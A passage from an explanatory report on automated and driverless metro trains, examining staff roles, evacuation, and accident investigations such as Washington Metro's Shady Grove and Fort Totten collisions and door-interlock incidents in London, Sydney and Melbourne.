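Many Japanese railways cannot easily copy Paris. A rural or suburban line may have dozens of level crossings, low platforms without doors, and too few passengers to pay for changing either. These railways also struggle to recruit drivers as the working-age population shrinks, and a driver needs months of training and a national licence.

Japan uses a grade called GoA2.5, which is not in the IEC table. The train drives itself, and an attendant without a driver's licence rides in the front cab. The attendant can trigger an emergency stop and guide passengers out of the train. JR Kyushu, the railway company for Japan's south-western island, began using GoA2.5 in regular service on the Kashii Line in Fukuoka in March 2024.

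By the IEC table's criteria, GoA2.5 is close to GoA2, since a person at the front still looks out for obstacles. But unlike a GoA2 driver, the attendant cannot switch to manual driving when the automation fails, and has to wait for the system to recover or for a qualified driver to arrive. JR Kyushu saves on training and accepts that some faults will cause longer delays.

The arrangement also depends on how much an emergency stop can help. On the braking figures used earlier, a train at 72 km/h needs 240 m to stop. If the attendant first sees a car on a crossing 100 m ahead, the train covers 40 m before the brakes take effect, slows over the remaining 60 m, and hits the car at about 60 km/h. A licensed driver would do no better, because a driver can see no farther than the attendant. The attendant's stop button helps much more on a straight line, near a station where the train is already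 slow, or after an impact, when the train must not continue.

### What drivers do that nobody wrote down

All these decisions assume that a railway knows what its drivers do. Researchers studied drivers' work in Helsinki, which planned to make its metro fully automatic in 2014. *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work* drew on interviews and field observation, and then a workshop where participants discussed material from their own work. A later article, *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011), combined three related studies.

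The researchers found that operating the train and its doors was only part of the driver's job. Drivers also anticipated, interpreted and reacted to events around them. For example, a driver might see somebody swaying near the platform edge and enter the station more slowly. If nothing then happens, the driver's decision won't appear in any incident report. Drivers were also an important link between the people who kept the metro running. The researchers concluded that automation could harm service and safety if the railway did not account for these roles.

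This is good evidence that the tasks exist, but it cannot show how many injuries they prevent or that a person on the train has to perform all of them. Platform doors, for example, make it much less important to notice somebody swaying near the edge. A driver who tells the control room about a strange smell in a tunnel is harder to replace, because nobody knows in advance which smell, noise or vibration will matter. The findings are most useful as a list of tasks that a railway should assign to somebody else before it removes the driver.

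Helsinki never got that far, because the city cancelled the project in 2015 after long delays. The metro's operator has since planned a new train control system that will still need a driver in the cab, for reasons that have more to do with the infrastructure than the drivers. According to Kaupunkiliikenne's *Improving metro capacity and reliability*, full automation would most likely require further investment in the core tunnels and every underground station.

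The original plan might not have saved wages either. RMT London Calling, a British rail union's website, reported that Helsinki meant to replace 83 drivers on €2,800 to €3,000 a month with 130 guards on €2,200. It said more guards were needed because they would often have to work in pairs for their own safety. On those figures, the monthly wage bill would have risen from €232,000–€249,000 to €286,000. The union feared that the guards were there to reassure passengers and would go once people were used to driverless trains, in which case the savings would have come later.

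### Evacuation and the open door

American unions make a more direct safety argument. John Samuelsen, the international president of the Transport Workers Union and a former New York subway worker, calls automation "a catastrophe waiting to happen". He says that without staff on board, passengers would have to evacuate themselves, which would be a disaster on a system with a third rail (McMurray 2026, *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*, Associated Press). The third rail runs beside the track and carries the current that powers the trains, and passengers who climb down before controllers have switched it off could touch it in the dark.

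Vance Tsuda, the project director of Honolulu's unattended Skyline, argues instead that even a partly automated railway is less safe than a fully automated one, because a person is far more likely than an automated system to overlook an open door and clear the train to leave. He told McMurray that Skyline had had no crashes or injuries associated with automation. However, the line opened in 2023, so its record is short, and it runs on an elevated track where few people or vehicles can get in the way.

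Both men may be right, because Tsuda objects to letting a person release a train, while Samuelsen worries about what happens after a train has stopped and cannot move. A railway can meet Tsuda's objection by making closed doors a condition of movement that nobody can override, as the British principles require, and still keep an attendant on board. An attendant with no power to start the train could still tell passengers to stay inside, confirm with the control room that the current is off, and lead them out.

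One person may not be able to do much to evacuate a full train. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a full ten-car BART train carried about 1,440 people with a single operator, and more in a crush. Most of those passengers would have to evacuate largely by themselves even with the operator on board. Boston trains used to carry one guard for every two cars in addition to the driver, reputedly so that guards could help in an evacuation. The rule stayed in the union contract even after one person could work all the doors on a train. If evacuation is the reason for keeping staff on board, the number of staff ought to depend on the number of passengers and the layout of the tunnel, but most railways have chosen either one person or none.

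Passengers may want staff on board for other reasons. In a European survey of 519 passengers, Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) found strong acceptance of GoA2 and GoA3, which keep a member of staff on the train. This acceptance is a reason to employ an attendant even where the safety case is weak, but it does not show which powers the attendant should have.

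### The American plans of 2026

Almost every American transit system still keeps a driver or operator on board. Honolulu's Skyline, which will be 19 miles (31 km) long when complete, is the largest exception. Los Angeles wants to build an automated underground line beneath the Santa Monica Mountains, and Washington has backed a plan that could take operators off one of its existing lines. Both projects include platform doors and are years from carrying passengers.

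McMurray reports that the Los Angeles line would use shorter, more frequent trains, the same trade-off Lille made in 1983. The project is still under environmental review. An older subway with a driver on each train crosses the same mountain range near Hollywood, so the city could end up with two tunnels through similar terrain but different people responsible for evacuating passengers.

Doing without drivers does not guarantee that an automated line will keep running. Jacksonville's driverless Skyway, in Florida, is about to stop running indefinitely because of budget cuts. Los Angeles also faces a difficult evacuation problem. Platform doors protect people at stations but can't help passengers on a train stopped deep under the mountains. If the line has no attendants, its designers will have to provide walkways, a reliable way to cut the current, and staff who can reach the train, and show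 that these work together before the line opens.

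## Washington Metro: one railway that tried several allocations

Washington's Metro opened in 1976 with trains that could drive themselves and an operator in every front cab. Since then, its managers have repeatedly changed the rules on when the operator should drive. The trains and protection equipment changed more slowly than the rules, so Metro's history allows rough before-and-after comparisons, although weather, traffic and maintenance also varied.

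The operator has a switch with three modes. In automatic mode, ATO drives while the operator watches the track and the console. In manual mode, the operator drives within the limits that ATP enforces. The third mode is manual driving with ATP cut out, for use only when faulty equipment prevents the use of the other two. Metro's rules required the control room's permission to change from automatic to manual on the main line, but the switch worked without that permission.

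### The notice of November 1995

For most of Metro's first 20 years, controllers routinely gave this permission in rain and snow. A written rule required manual driving in bad weather and limited trains to 25 mph (40 km/h) as they entered stations. From 1988, operators also drove manually once a week for practice. From 1991, they drove the first trip each morning manually, in case moisture or a forgotten tool was on the rails.

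Metro ended all of this within a few days, according to *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. Between 11 and 14 November 1995, in wet weather, Metro recorded 77 incidents of wheel flats, worn spots that form when a locked wheel slides along the rail. A bad one can break a wheel or the rail. One group of engineers blamed the operators' manual braking and suggested restricting manual driving in winter storms, perhaps on part of the system first. Their director wanted more tests and did not pass the suggestion to top management.

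On 17 November the control room superintendent nevertheless issued a notice barring controllers from authorising manual driving "except in an emergency situation", which it did not define. In bad weather, controllers were to slow trains by setting performance levels, which cap speed and acceleration. The notice also cancelled the manual first trip, and a memorandum three days later cancelled the weekly practice. The memorandum reminded operators that they needed permission to drive manually, but did not mention that controllers could now give it only in an emergency. Metro's safety office had no part in the decision, although the formal procedure for changing a safety rule would have involved it.

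NTSB counted 82 wheel flats in the six weeks before the change and 92 in the six weeks after, and criticised managers for not checking whether their policy worked. The criticism is fair, but the comparison is weak because it leaves out the week of 12 to 18 November, which had 76 flats according to NTSB's weekly figures. The notice came out on the Friday of that week. If the "before" period includes that week, the total falls from 150 to 92. But flats would probably have fallen after such a bad week anyway, so neither comparison shows whether the notice helped.

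The evidence on station overruns is stronger. In an overrun, a train stops too far along the platform, leaving some or all of its doors beyond the end. Metro recorded 14 overruns in the first 17 days of November, 49 in the remaining 13 days, and 85 in December. Less rain and snow fell in the second part of November than in the first. The NTSB accepted that other factors may have contributed, but thought the increase should have prompted an investigation. Metro's managers regarded overruns as an inconvenience to passengers.

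### Shady Grove, 6 January 1996

Snow began falling on the evening of Saturday 6 January. Two controllers were looking after the Red Line, one speaking to operators by radio and the other setting routes and performance levels. Soon after the controllers' shift began at 10 pm, operators started reporting overruns on slippery rails.

The second controller told investigators that he had asked the superintendent several times between 10:00 and 10:30 to allow manual driving, and that the superintendent had refused each time. The superintendent did not recall the requests but said he would have refused them, because he had instructions to allow manual driving only in an emergency. None of the requests was specifically about train T-111, which later crashed.

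At 10:18 the train ahead of T-111 overran Twinbrook station by one car, and the radio controller told its operator to stay in automatic. At 10:22 the controller's colleague set the most restrictive performance level for trains leaving Twinbrook, with a top speed of 49 mph (79 km/h). At 10:27 T-111 overran Twinbrook by all four of its cars, even though its speed limit on the way there was only 44 mph (71 km/h). The radio controller told the operator to skip the stop and continue to Rockville in automatic. At 10:31 T-111 overran Rockville by one car, and the controller told the operator to let passengers on and off through the other three cars.

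This routine instruction caused the train to lose its speed limit. A train temporarily loses its performance level while it serves a station, and the track equipment sends the level again once the doors have closed. T-111's receiver was in its front car, which was now beyond the station's track circuit, so it missed the message. The train defaulted to the highest level available, 75 mph (121 km/h), instead of the 59 mph (95 km/h) that controllers had set at Rockville. Performance levels were part of automatic train supervision, a traffic management system that was not designed to be fail-safe. The November notice had made performance levels the only approved way to slow trains for snow.

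At 10:35 the operator reported that both speed limits on his console read 75 mph, while the train was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). The radio controller told him to continue in automatic and explained that the overrun at Rockville had caused the high reading. At 10:36 the operator reported that the train had reached 75 mph. At 10:37 the controller, by now concerned, asked whether the speed had dropped. The operator replied that it was "down to 35/35", which were the two limits on the console. The train was still travelling at more than 50 mph (80 km/h), about 350 m from the platform.

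The controller took the answer to mean that the system was slowing the train as it should. He later said he had not felt the situation was an emergency in which he could overrule the system, "put my job on the line" and tell the operator to switch to manual control.

T-111 passed its stopping point at about 36 mph (58 km/h). It ran 143 m beyond the platform and hit an empty spare train at 22 to 29 mph (35 to 47 km/h). The operator died, and the two passengers were unhurt. Managers had told staff orally to keep spare trains off the track that arriving trains used, but staff often left them there, and both controllers knew it.

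ATP had worked as designed throughout. It lowered the permitted speed in steps as the train approached, but its designers had assumed that trains would slow by at least 0.74 m/s every second. T-111 slowed by about 0.5, and ATP could not check whether a train was meeting the assumed rate. Metro's specification for the cars' wheel-slide equipment allowed a rate as low as 0.39 on very slippery rail. This mismatch had probably existed for most of Metro's history, and manual driving in bad weather had hidden it.

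Manual driving alone might not have saved T-111. NTSB later ran test trains over the same track, with the rails sprayed to make them slippery. In three runs, two of them driven manually, the train needed more than the 1,043 m between T-111's braking point and the spare train to stop. In another manual run, the train began braking at 57 mph (92 km/h) and stopped in 455 m. To prevent the collision, the operator would have had to slow down well before the usual braking point, as the old bad-weather rule required by limiting trains to 25 mph into stations.

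After the collision, staff also had trouble cutting power to the third rail. A controller tried to do it remotely, but a circuit breaker did not respond. Someone at the scene could have used a nearby emergency switch, but managers left the rail live so that other trains could reach the station. Metro staff at the scene passed the firefighters' requests to cut the power to the yard tower, which did not control that section. With only two passengers aboard, the delay did little harm, but on a crowded train it could have led to deaths.

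### What the operator could do and what he was allowed to do

T-111's operator was physically able to stop the train by pressing either the ATO stop button, which applies the brakes without using the emergency brake, or the emergency button. He could also turn the mode switch and drive the train himself. But he could not slow it while leaving it in automatic.

The operator's authority was less clear. A standing rule let operators stop for the safety of their passengers whatever the control room ordered, and the person in charge of training operators said he should have stopped when his limit rose above 59 mph. But he had been driving trains for only two months and had almost certainly never driven in such weather, and a far more experienced controller was telling him to continue. He also did not know about the November notice, so he could not have known that the controller felt unable to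 offer him manual driving. The NTSB thought the controller's replies may have given him a false sense of security.

Under the notice, the controller could still stop T-111. But he told investigators that when he had asked before about trains running at 75 mph, he was told to let them continue in automatic. Controllers could send a new performance level only at a station, so a train stopped between stations could proceed at a lower speed only if somebody drove it manually. Because Metro had restricted the power to change mode, stopping a train was much less useful.

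After the accident, Metro's managers disagreed about what the rule had been. A board in the control room listed 59 mph as the maximum speed for the whole system. The deputy general manager called running at 75 mph a bad decision in any weather. The general superintendent for rail transportation said the controller had acted properly given what was known at the time. The controller had less than two minutes to settle the question between the operator's first report and his last.

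The NTSB determined that failures by Metro's management and board were the probable cause of the accident. They had made automatic driving standard in all weather without understanding the limits of the train control system. They had also not let controllers and supervisors use their own judgement on safety, and had failed to enforce the ban on leaving spare trains in the path of arriving ones.

On 2 February 1996 Metro issued a special order repeating the standing rule that operators "have the ultimate and final responsibility for the safety of the passengers". If anyone, regardless of rank, gave an operator an unsafe instruction, the operator had to stop, tell the control room and wait until satisfied that it was safe to continue. The operator could therefore both stop the train and veto its release.

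The order's more specific instructions, which included a 49 mph limit in bad weather, were probably more useful. An operator whose console showed a higher limit had to report it to the control room at once, or stop if they could not reach it. A controller who received the report had to order the operator to stop and then drive manually to the next station. An inexperienced operator could act on a number more easily than on a general responsibility for safety, and the controller no longer had to decide whether the situation was an emergency.

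### Fort Totten, 22 June 2009

The 1996 order relied on the operator recognising danger in time to act. In 2009, an operator on the same line had only seconds to do so.

Metro detects trains with track circuits, each covering one section of line. A transmitter at one end sends a signal through the rails to a receiver at the other. If the signal arrives, it energises a relay, and the train control system treats the section as empty. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the relay loses power and the system treats the section as occupied. The circuit is designed to be fail-safe, so a lost signal stops trains.

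A false signal can make an occupied track appear empty. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), a transmitter module near Fort Totten station had begun to produce an unwanted oscillation, which leaked through the metal equipment rack into the receiver. The oscillation resembled the real signal closely enough to keep the relay energised while a train stood on the track.

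The fault became dangerous five days before the accident, when a crew replaced one of the devices that connect the circuit to the rails and raised the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent. In later tests the circuit failed to detect trains at 55 per cent but not at 30 or 60. The crew noticed the circuit flickering between occupied and empty, and staff opened a work order. Maintenance technicians who did not know about the work order then tested the circuit at one end, where it still worked. Nobody acted on the work order before the accident.

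During those five days the circuit failed to detect almost every train that crossed it. The same fault cut off the trains' speed commands, because the equipment sends commands only to sections it registers as occupied. A train without a command brakes to a stop, but each train had enough momentum to roll into the next section, where the equipment detected it again.

On the afternoon of 22 June, train 214 was following another train closely, and its operator was driving manually. Train 214 entered the faulty section at only about 25 mph and stopped with its whole length inside it. Train 112 was behind it in automatic. At 4:56:41 pm, the speed command for train 112 dropped to zero because train 214 was ahead. When train 214 was no longer detected, ATP treated the line as clear, and at 4:57:20 the command returned to 55 mph (89 km/h). Train 112 accelerated around a curve and hit the stationary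 train at about 49 mph. Nine people died, including the operator of train 112, and 52 went to hospital.

ATP permitted the collision because it calculated each command only from the sections that registered as occupied at that moment. It kept no record of where trains had been, so it did not account for train 214, which had been detected shortly before and had not reappeared farther along the line. Separating ATP from ATO did not help, because ATO followed the speed limit it received. An operator driving manually would have seen the same 55 mph limit on the console.

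### What people could see

The operator of train 112 had reason to think the system was working. A passenger recalled that when train 112 stopped, she announced that another train was ahead. When train 112 started again, that would have suggested the other train had moved on. In tests, NTSB found that she could have glimpsed part of train 214 from about 360 m, but could have seen it fully, with both tail lights, only from 143 m. If she had braked immediately at 143 m, the trains would still have collided at about 24 mph (39 km/h). If she had braked three seconds later, they would have collided at about 44 mph.

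NTSB concluded that she did not have enough time to stop once the train came fully into view. Investigators found her emergency button pressed. A Metro train at 55 mph normally needs roughly 260 m to stop under emergency braking, including a 2-second delay, so she might have prevented the collision by braking when she first glimpsed the other train. But she would have had to conclude, after seeing only part of a train on a curve, that it was stationary and that her speed command was wrong.

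Controllers had even less information to act on. They could speak to operators and change signals at some locations, but could not alter ATP's speed commands. Their displays also depended on the same faulty detection. Across Metro, the software raised about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, or nearly one a minute. It classed them as minor and deleted each one after 60 seconds if nobody acknowledged it. If a train went undetected for 30 seconds, the software removed it from the display without an alarm. Designers had added this feature to remove "ghost" trains, which faulty circuits created on the display more than 1,000 times a week. NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to know about the danger or warn either operator.

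Train 214's operator was breaking a rule by driving manually. He did not trust ATO to stop with all the doors at the platform, so he always drove to the far end, where an eight-car train would stop. He defended this by citing operators' "ultimate and final responsibility" for their passengers, the phrase Metro had reissued after Shady Grove. The NTSB rejected this defence because the provision was meant for unusual cases in which following a rule would create a risk. His low speed was one reason the train stopped inside the faulty section, but the fault affected trains in both modes, and an automatic train could also have entered slowly in heavy traffic.

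### The warning at Rosslyn

Operators had caught the same kind of failure four years earlier. On 7 June 2005, trains were queuing in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn stations when a track circuit failed to detect a stationary train. The operator of the automatic train behind it saw that his train was not slowing and pressed the ATO stop button. He estimated that he stopped about 15 m short. When the queue moved forward, the circuit failed to detect his train too, and the next operator had to use the emergency brake, stopping about 6 m short.

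The first operator's report of a problem with speed commands did not convey how serious the failure was. About an hour and a half later, an engineer working on another fault overheard someone mention the emergency braking and asked for the data. He and two colleagues found the faulty circuit and immediately limited that stretch of line to one train at a time.

Engineers replaced every part of the Rosslyn circuit without establishing the cause. They wrote software to search past records for trains that had gone undetected, and recommended running it every month. A new bulletin required technicians to test circuits in the middle as well as at the transmitter end. After Fort Totten, Metro could find no records of the monthly checks, and none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about the new test. An engineer had kept the old Rosslyn modules in his office, and when investigators had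 them tested, they found a similar oscillation. Stored data showed that the circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988.

The two operators at Rosslyn prevented collisions there, but trains elsewhere were still at risk unless Metro found and fixed the same fault in other circuits. The NTSB judged that the new test would have exposed the faulty circuit at Fort Totten. The probable cause in its report included both the failure of the circuit modules and Metro's failure to use the test across the system.

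After the Fort Totten collision, Metro switched all its trains to manual driving. The change did not fix train detection, which worked the same way in manual and automatic modes. A train would no longer accelerate until its operator moved the handle, but an operator who saw a 55 mph limit on the console might well have moved it. Manual driving remained the rule for 15 years.

### Back to automatic driving

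Metro needed outside consent to bring automatic driving back. In 1995 its managers had changed the rules without consulting even their own safety office, and NTSB found after the Fort Totten collision that Metro's regional oversight committee lacked the authority to do its job. Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia later created a stronger, independent body, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, to take over safety oversight.

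During the manual years, operators were banned from using automatic mode, but it still worked and a few used it. Enforcing the ban depended on someone noticing a violation. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Automatic Train Control Violations* (2024) describes two cases. In March 2023 an operator switched to automatic out of curiosity, having done so on an earlier trip to rest their hands. The train overran a station by one and a half cars. The control room's display showed that the train was in automatic, but the controllers missed it. A year later another operator ran an empty train through seven stations in automatic. Metro found out only because a technician was examining records for a different incident.

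Overruns had also continued under manual driving. Metro reported 144 across the system in 2023 and 155 in the first nine months of 2024.

On 9 December 2024 the commission allowed Metro to run Red Line passenger trains automatically and return to higher speeds. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025) reports 133 overruns on the line by 28 January 2025, 119 of them in automatic. That is about 19 a week on one line, compared with fewer than three a week across the system in 2023. Some trains also stopped short or entered stations too fast. Metro changed the driving mode and the speed at the same time, so it is unclear from these figures how much each contributed.

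Metro thought operators were possibly causing the problem by pressing two buttons, the ATO stop button and one that cancelled the programmed station stop. It told them never to use the cancel button, and to press ATO stop only if the train lost the signal for its programmed stop or was still travelling faster than 20 mph (32 km/h) at a marker near the end of its approach. As in 1995, Metro responded by limiting what operators could do, but this time it gave them definite conditions for intervening.

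The commission also checked that the instruction had reached staff. After both fatal accidents, the NTSB had found that important safety instructions were not reaching them. Commission inspectors visited a training class unannounced on 5 February and found that the slides were up to date and that the instructors and students had signed for the new directive. This showed that the training had changed, but not that trains were stopping more accurately.

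By April 2025, the Red Line had recorded about 220 overruns since automatic driving returned. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission refused to let Metro extend automatic driving to the Yellow and Green lines, or use it with passengers on any line except the Red. It said Metro had not adequately identified and dealt with the overrun hazards already seen (*Minutes*, 2025). One danger was that a train running past its stopping point could hit people working on the track.

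The commission wanted a detailed analysis of the overruns and evidence that Metro had restored its protections for track workers. It also asked for a software update on the newest trains and a programme to check that staff were following the rules. It would accept either proof that Metro had disabled the cancel button or a schedule for doing so. On 13 May it was still waiting for this material, but it gave its consent later that month. Because the commission had asked partly for plans for future work, its consent is better evidence that Metro had satisfied its regulator than that the overruns had stopped.

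Metro's draft operating plan of 2024 still required manual driving in several situations, including severe weather and other low-grip conditions, work crews on the track, and trains running in both directions on a single track. Operators also had to drive in yards, between yards and terminals, and whenever a train was out of passenger service. The weather rule reverses the 1995 notice. It also means that operators who drive less often in normal service must take over when the rails are slippery, so they need regular practice, which the NTSB recommended after Shady Grove.

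The plan that Washington backed in 2026 would put unattended trains on the Red Line from 2033. Platform doors would make accurate stopping even more important, because a train that overran could leave its doors facing a wall or a closed panel. The Red Line also has long outdoor stretches, including the sites of both fatal collisions. With no operator on board to drive in snow, Metro would need either automatic trains that could handle very slippery rails or a firm rule for when to suspend service.

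## Accidents in which people took over from or bypassed the automation

The protection equipment was switched on in both of Washington's fatal collisions, although at Fort Totten it was using false information. In Kuala Lumpur, London, Sydney and Melbourne, trains moved without a protection that should have kept them stationary. People had switched off that protection or cancelled its substitute in the first three cities, and a timer had switched it off in Melbourne.

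### Kuala Lumpur: two trains in one tunnel

Each train on Kuala Lumpur's driverless Kelana Jaya line has two on-board computers, a main one and a backup, that link it to the control room. On 24 May 2021 the main computer on Train 40 failed at 6:26 pm. Its passengers got off, and the train headed for the depot, still driving itself. *Communication breakdown led to LRT crash, probe concludes* (Mohsen, 2021) reports that the backup failed as well at 8:13 pm and that the train stopped in the tunnel between KLCC and Kampung Baru stations, as its fail-safe design required.

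Controllers could no longer operate the train, so they sent a hostler, an employee who drives failed trains by hand. He was supposed to restart both computers and drive past Kampung Baru to a point near Dang Wangi station, where the train could return to automatic running. But he drove in the opposite direction, back towards KLCC.

Controllers had held Train 81 at KLCC, with 213 passengers aboard, for about 10 minutes under a manual route reservation. MalaysiaNow's *Technical problems, communication failure behind LRT collision, says transport minister* describes the reservation as protection for Train 40 until it was running automatically again. The controllers then lifted the reservation without confirming that Train 40 was back in automatic operation. Train 81 set off, and the two trains collided at 8:33 pm, according to Malay Mail.

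Accounts of the injuries differ. Free Malaysia Today's *Critical SOPs were ignored in LRT crash* (2021) reports 47 passengers seriously injured and the rest slightly, which would mean all 213 were hurt. Mohsen reports that 64 went to hospital, six of them to intensive care. Media Selangor's *Rapid Rail fined RM100,000 for failing to ensure track safety* (2026) gives 65 injured out of 213 involved.

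Without its computers, Train 40 could no longer report its position or enforce its own movement authority, so three human checks replaced these functions. The hostler had to know which way he was facing and report the numbers of the track sections he passed so that controllers could follow him. The controllers had to keep Train 81 out of the tunnel until he had finished.

These checks were less independent than they looked because they relied on the hostler reporting section numbers. He did not report them, perhaps because he could not make out the markers in the tunnel, and the controllers did not ask. Without the numbers, the controllers could not tell that he was going the wrong way and had no sound basis for lifting the reservation.

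Software could have checked whether Train 40 had returned to automatic running, the condition for cancelling the reservation. A train running automatically communicates with the control room, and Train 40 was not doing so. The software could have blocked the cancellation until communication resumed, with a separate procedure for a train that never recovers. The investigating committee's 23 recommendations included better electronic detection of trains that have lost contact.

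A similar mistake in Sydney caused no harm. In March 2015 a driver took a passenger train 761 m in the wrong direction, with only himself and a guard on board, and came close to a freight train. Occupational Health & Safety's *Fatigue, High Workload Cited in ATSB Investigative Report* (2016) reports that a network control officer contacted him and told him to stop. The controllers in Kuala Lumpur had no way to learn of their hostler's mistake in time unless he told them where he was.

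In 2021 the head of the Malaysian investigation said that the trains were well maintained and that staff had not fully followed procedures. In April 2026 the Land Public Transport Agency upheld a penalty of 100,000 ringgit against the operator, Rapid Rail, saying that a failure to maintain the track had made it impossible to operate the train safely, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Apad upholds RM100,000 compound on Rapid Rail over 2021 LRT crash* (2026). Both findings can be true, since one is about trains and the other about track, but they point to different remedies. A court may eventually examine the evidence, as Free Malaysia Today's *Trial of LRT crash victim's suit against Prasarana fixed for 2028* (2024) reports that one injured passenger's claim is due for trial in January 2028.

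### The Jubilee line: the wrong switch

London's Jubilee line, like the Victoria line, has automatic trains with an operator in the cab. On 1 September 2018, a train stopped at Finchley Road, where some of its doors opened without a command from the operator, others stayed shut, and none responded to his controls. *Train travelling with doors open on the Jubilee line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), traces this to computers that had probably restarted after faulty fans and passenger information equipment overloaded them with error messages.

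The operator pressed the close button 19 times without noticing that the doors did not respond, because he was concentrating on getting them open. He then reached for a switch that lets an operator open the doors when the normal controls are disabled, but turned the door interlock cut-out instead. The cut-out bypasses the circuit that stops a train from leaving with its doors open. After turning it, he pressed the close button eight more times, and the doors still did not respond.

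The two switches were hard to confuse. The cut-out was higher on the panel, under its own flap, and the operator had to break a plastic seal to turn it. But in yearly training, operators practised breaking the seal and turning the cut-out, while they only discussed the other switch, because a depot could not easily reproduce the conditions for using it. RAIB thought the operator might have come to associate the cut-out with every kind of door fault.

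Operators could break the seal without asking anyone, but needed the control room's permission to move the train afterwards. This operator did not ask for permission because he did not realise which switch he had turned. The control room did not call him. Controllers would not normally call an operator about a delay of less than two minutes, and the train left after 1 minute 57 seconds.

The driver could have noticed the problem from two indications in the cab. A blue light that shows when every door is closed stayed dark, but sunlight in the cab may have made this hard to see. A message about the cut-out appeared silently on a screen on the far side of the cab. London Underground's specification for these trains required an audible warning, and a 1998 check recorded one as fitted. RAIB found no such warning in 2018 and could not establish what had happened to it.

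The operator pressed the start buttons, and the train drove itself to West Hampstead with 10 of its 28 doorways open. It reached 62 km/h during the 56-second trip. None of the 30 or so passengers fell out. They didn't use the alarm on the way, perhaps because the operator had just announced that he would deal with a door problem at the next station. RAIB found that some operators wrongly believed the automatic system would never move a train with its doors open.

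In 2011 a Victoria line train left Warren Street with all its doors open after the operator turned the same kind of switch. London Underground then added an audible warning to Victoria line trains but did not check whether its other trains needed one. Central line trains already had a stronger safeguard, because turning the cut-out prevented an automatic start. RAIB thought the same safeguard might have prevented the incident at Finchley Road, since the operator would have needed permission to drive manually and would probably have described the fault when he asked for it.

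London Underground was slow to follow up. *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2023), a letter from the Office of Rail and Road, records that the company had fitted stronger seals and larger warning labels but was still studying an audible alarm. For the Northern line, which has similar trains, the alarm was part of a software package that would cost about £1.5 million and take 30 months. The company had concluded from a risk assessment that this work could wait for the next planned modifications. It also argued that the cut-out could not be removed altogether, because staff need it to move a train whose doors have failed.

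### Sydney: one door on a full train

Sydney's M1 metro has no drivers. Shortly after 8 am on 2 April 2025, a door on a packed train developed a fault at Chatswood station. Controllers failed to fix it remotely, then told two staff on board to close it by hand. *Metro passengers left hanging on as door stays open on driverless train* (O'Sullivan, 2025) reports that the train left with the door open and ran at high speed to Crows Nest while the two staff stood in front of the doorway and kept passengers back. The door was open for two minutes, according to Railway Supply's *Sydney Metro safety faces scrutiny after open door incident*.

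It is unclear what the staff switched off. A sign above the door read "This door is out of service", which suggests that they had isolated that one door so that the train could move without it being closed. If so, the train's equipment would not have distinguished an open door from one that staff had locked shut. The British principles forbid a train from moving in this way until its doors are proved closed.

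The staff could see that the door was open. It is less clear whether the controllers also knew, since they had asked for it to be closed. The operator's chief executive said that the two staff members stood by the door "to enable the train to complete its short journey", so somebody seems to have decided that guarding the doorway was enough. Emptying the train at Chatswood would have delayed a line that runs a train every four minutes at that hour.

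The state's transport minister, John Graham, said that overriding the door manually was not the correct procedure, and the operator tightened its rules on manual overrides. FBEU's *Safety Failures on Sydney Metro* (2025), a bulletin from the state's firefighters' union, reported on 11 April that the national rail safety regulator was investigating. The regulator's findings do not appear to be public as of December 2026, so "procedural error" remains the minister's account, and it does not explain why the equipment let the train leave.

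### Melbourne: a protection that switched itself off

On the night of 22 February 2014, a group of young people boarded a train at Melbourne's Heyington station and held a door open for friends. The train had a driver and no automatic driving system, but an interlock cut power to the motors while any door was open. The driver pressed the close button and tried to leave after 5 seconds and again after 30, but the interlock stopped him both times. He asked passengers to stand clear. About two minutes after pressing the button, he tried a third time, and the train moved with the door still open. An 18-year-old ran to board it, fell into the wide gap between the train and the curved platform, and died.

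The interlock was working as designed. Pressing the close button started a 60-second timer, after which the motors could draw power again whether or not the doors had closed. Metro Trains Melbourne, the operator, considered this "imperative" because a faulty door would otherwise strand a train and block the line behind it. In effect, the timer bypassed the interlock whenever a door was still open after a minute, and it could not distinguish a broken sensor from a person in the doorway.

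The driver had no separate signal that the interlock had lapsed. A blue light flashed while a door was open, and it kept flashing in the same way after the 60 seconds. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Fatality at Heyington Railway Station* (2016) judged this warning inadequate. Once the interlock had lapsed, the only limit on the driver was the operator's procedures, which prohibited him from leaving with the light flashing unless the passengers had got off.

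He told the ATSB that he had seen a steady light and had not known about the timer. He believed that the train could not move with a door open. If so, the timer may have misled him badly, because after two failed attempts, the success of the third would have seemed to prove that the door had closed.

The coroner was less willing to accept this. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Inquest into the Death of Mitchell Luke Callaghan*, found that the light must have been flashing and that the driver's training had covered the timer. He also knew that another type of train he drove had one. But she did not find him dishonest and could not determine why he left. She named the timer and the gap as contributing factors, and observed that a camera in the cab would have settled the dispute. She made her findings more than 12 years after the accident.

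The ATSB's *The train could be moved with the carriage doors open* describes how Metro replaced the timer with a key-operated switch. The motors now get no power while a door appears open, unless an authorised person turns the key. Metro finished the change in June 2021. Its Siemens trains had always required a deliberate override, so a safer design was already in use on the same network when the accident happened.

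Passengers could also force open the doors of Melbourne's older Comeng trains while the trains were moving, because the doors lacked effective locks. ONRSR (2026), the national rail safety regulator, reports no cases in the eight months after a later fix.

### Do people cause most of the risk?

These cases seem to support Vance Tsuda's view that a person is more likely than a machine to send off a train with an open door. They even support a stronger version of it, because the equipment had failed into a safe state and the danger began when people got the trains moving again. Train 40 was stopped in its tunnel, and the trains at Finchley Road and Chatswood were stopped at platforms.

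People on an automated railway mostly take over when something has already gone wrong. RAIB's *Report 06/2019* (2019), a statement by its chief inspector, stresses that the Jubilee line fault came suddenly and that the operator had never encountered it before. Until then, the automation had handled the easy trips.

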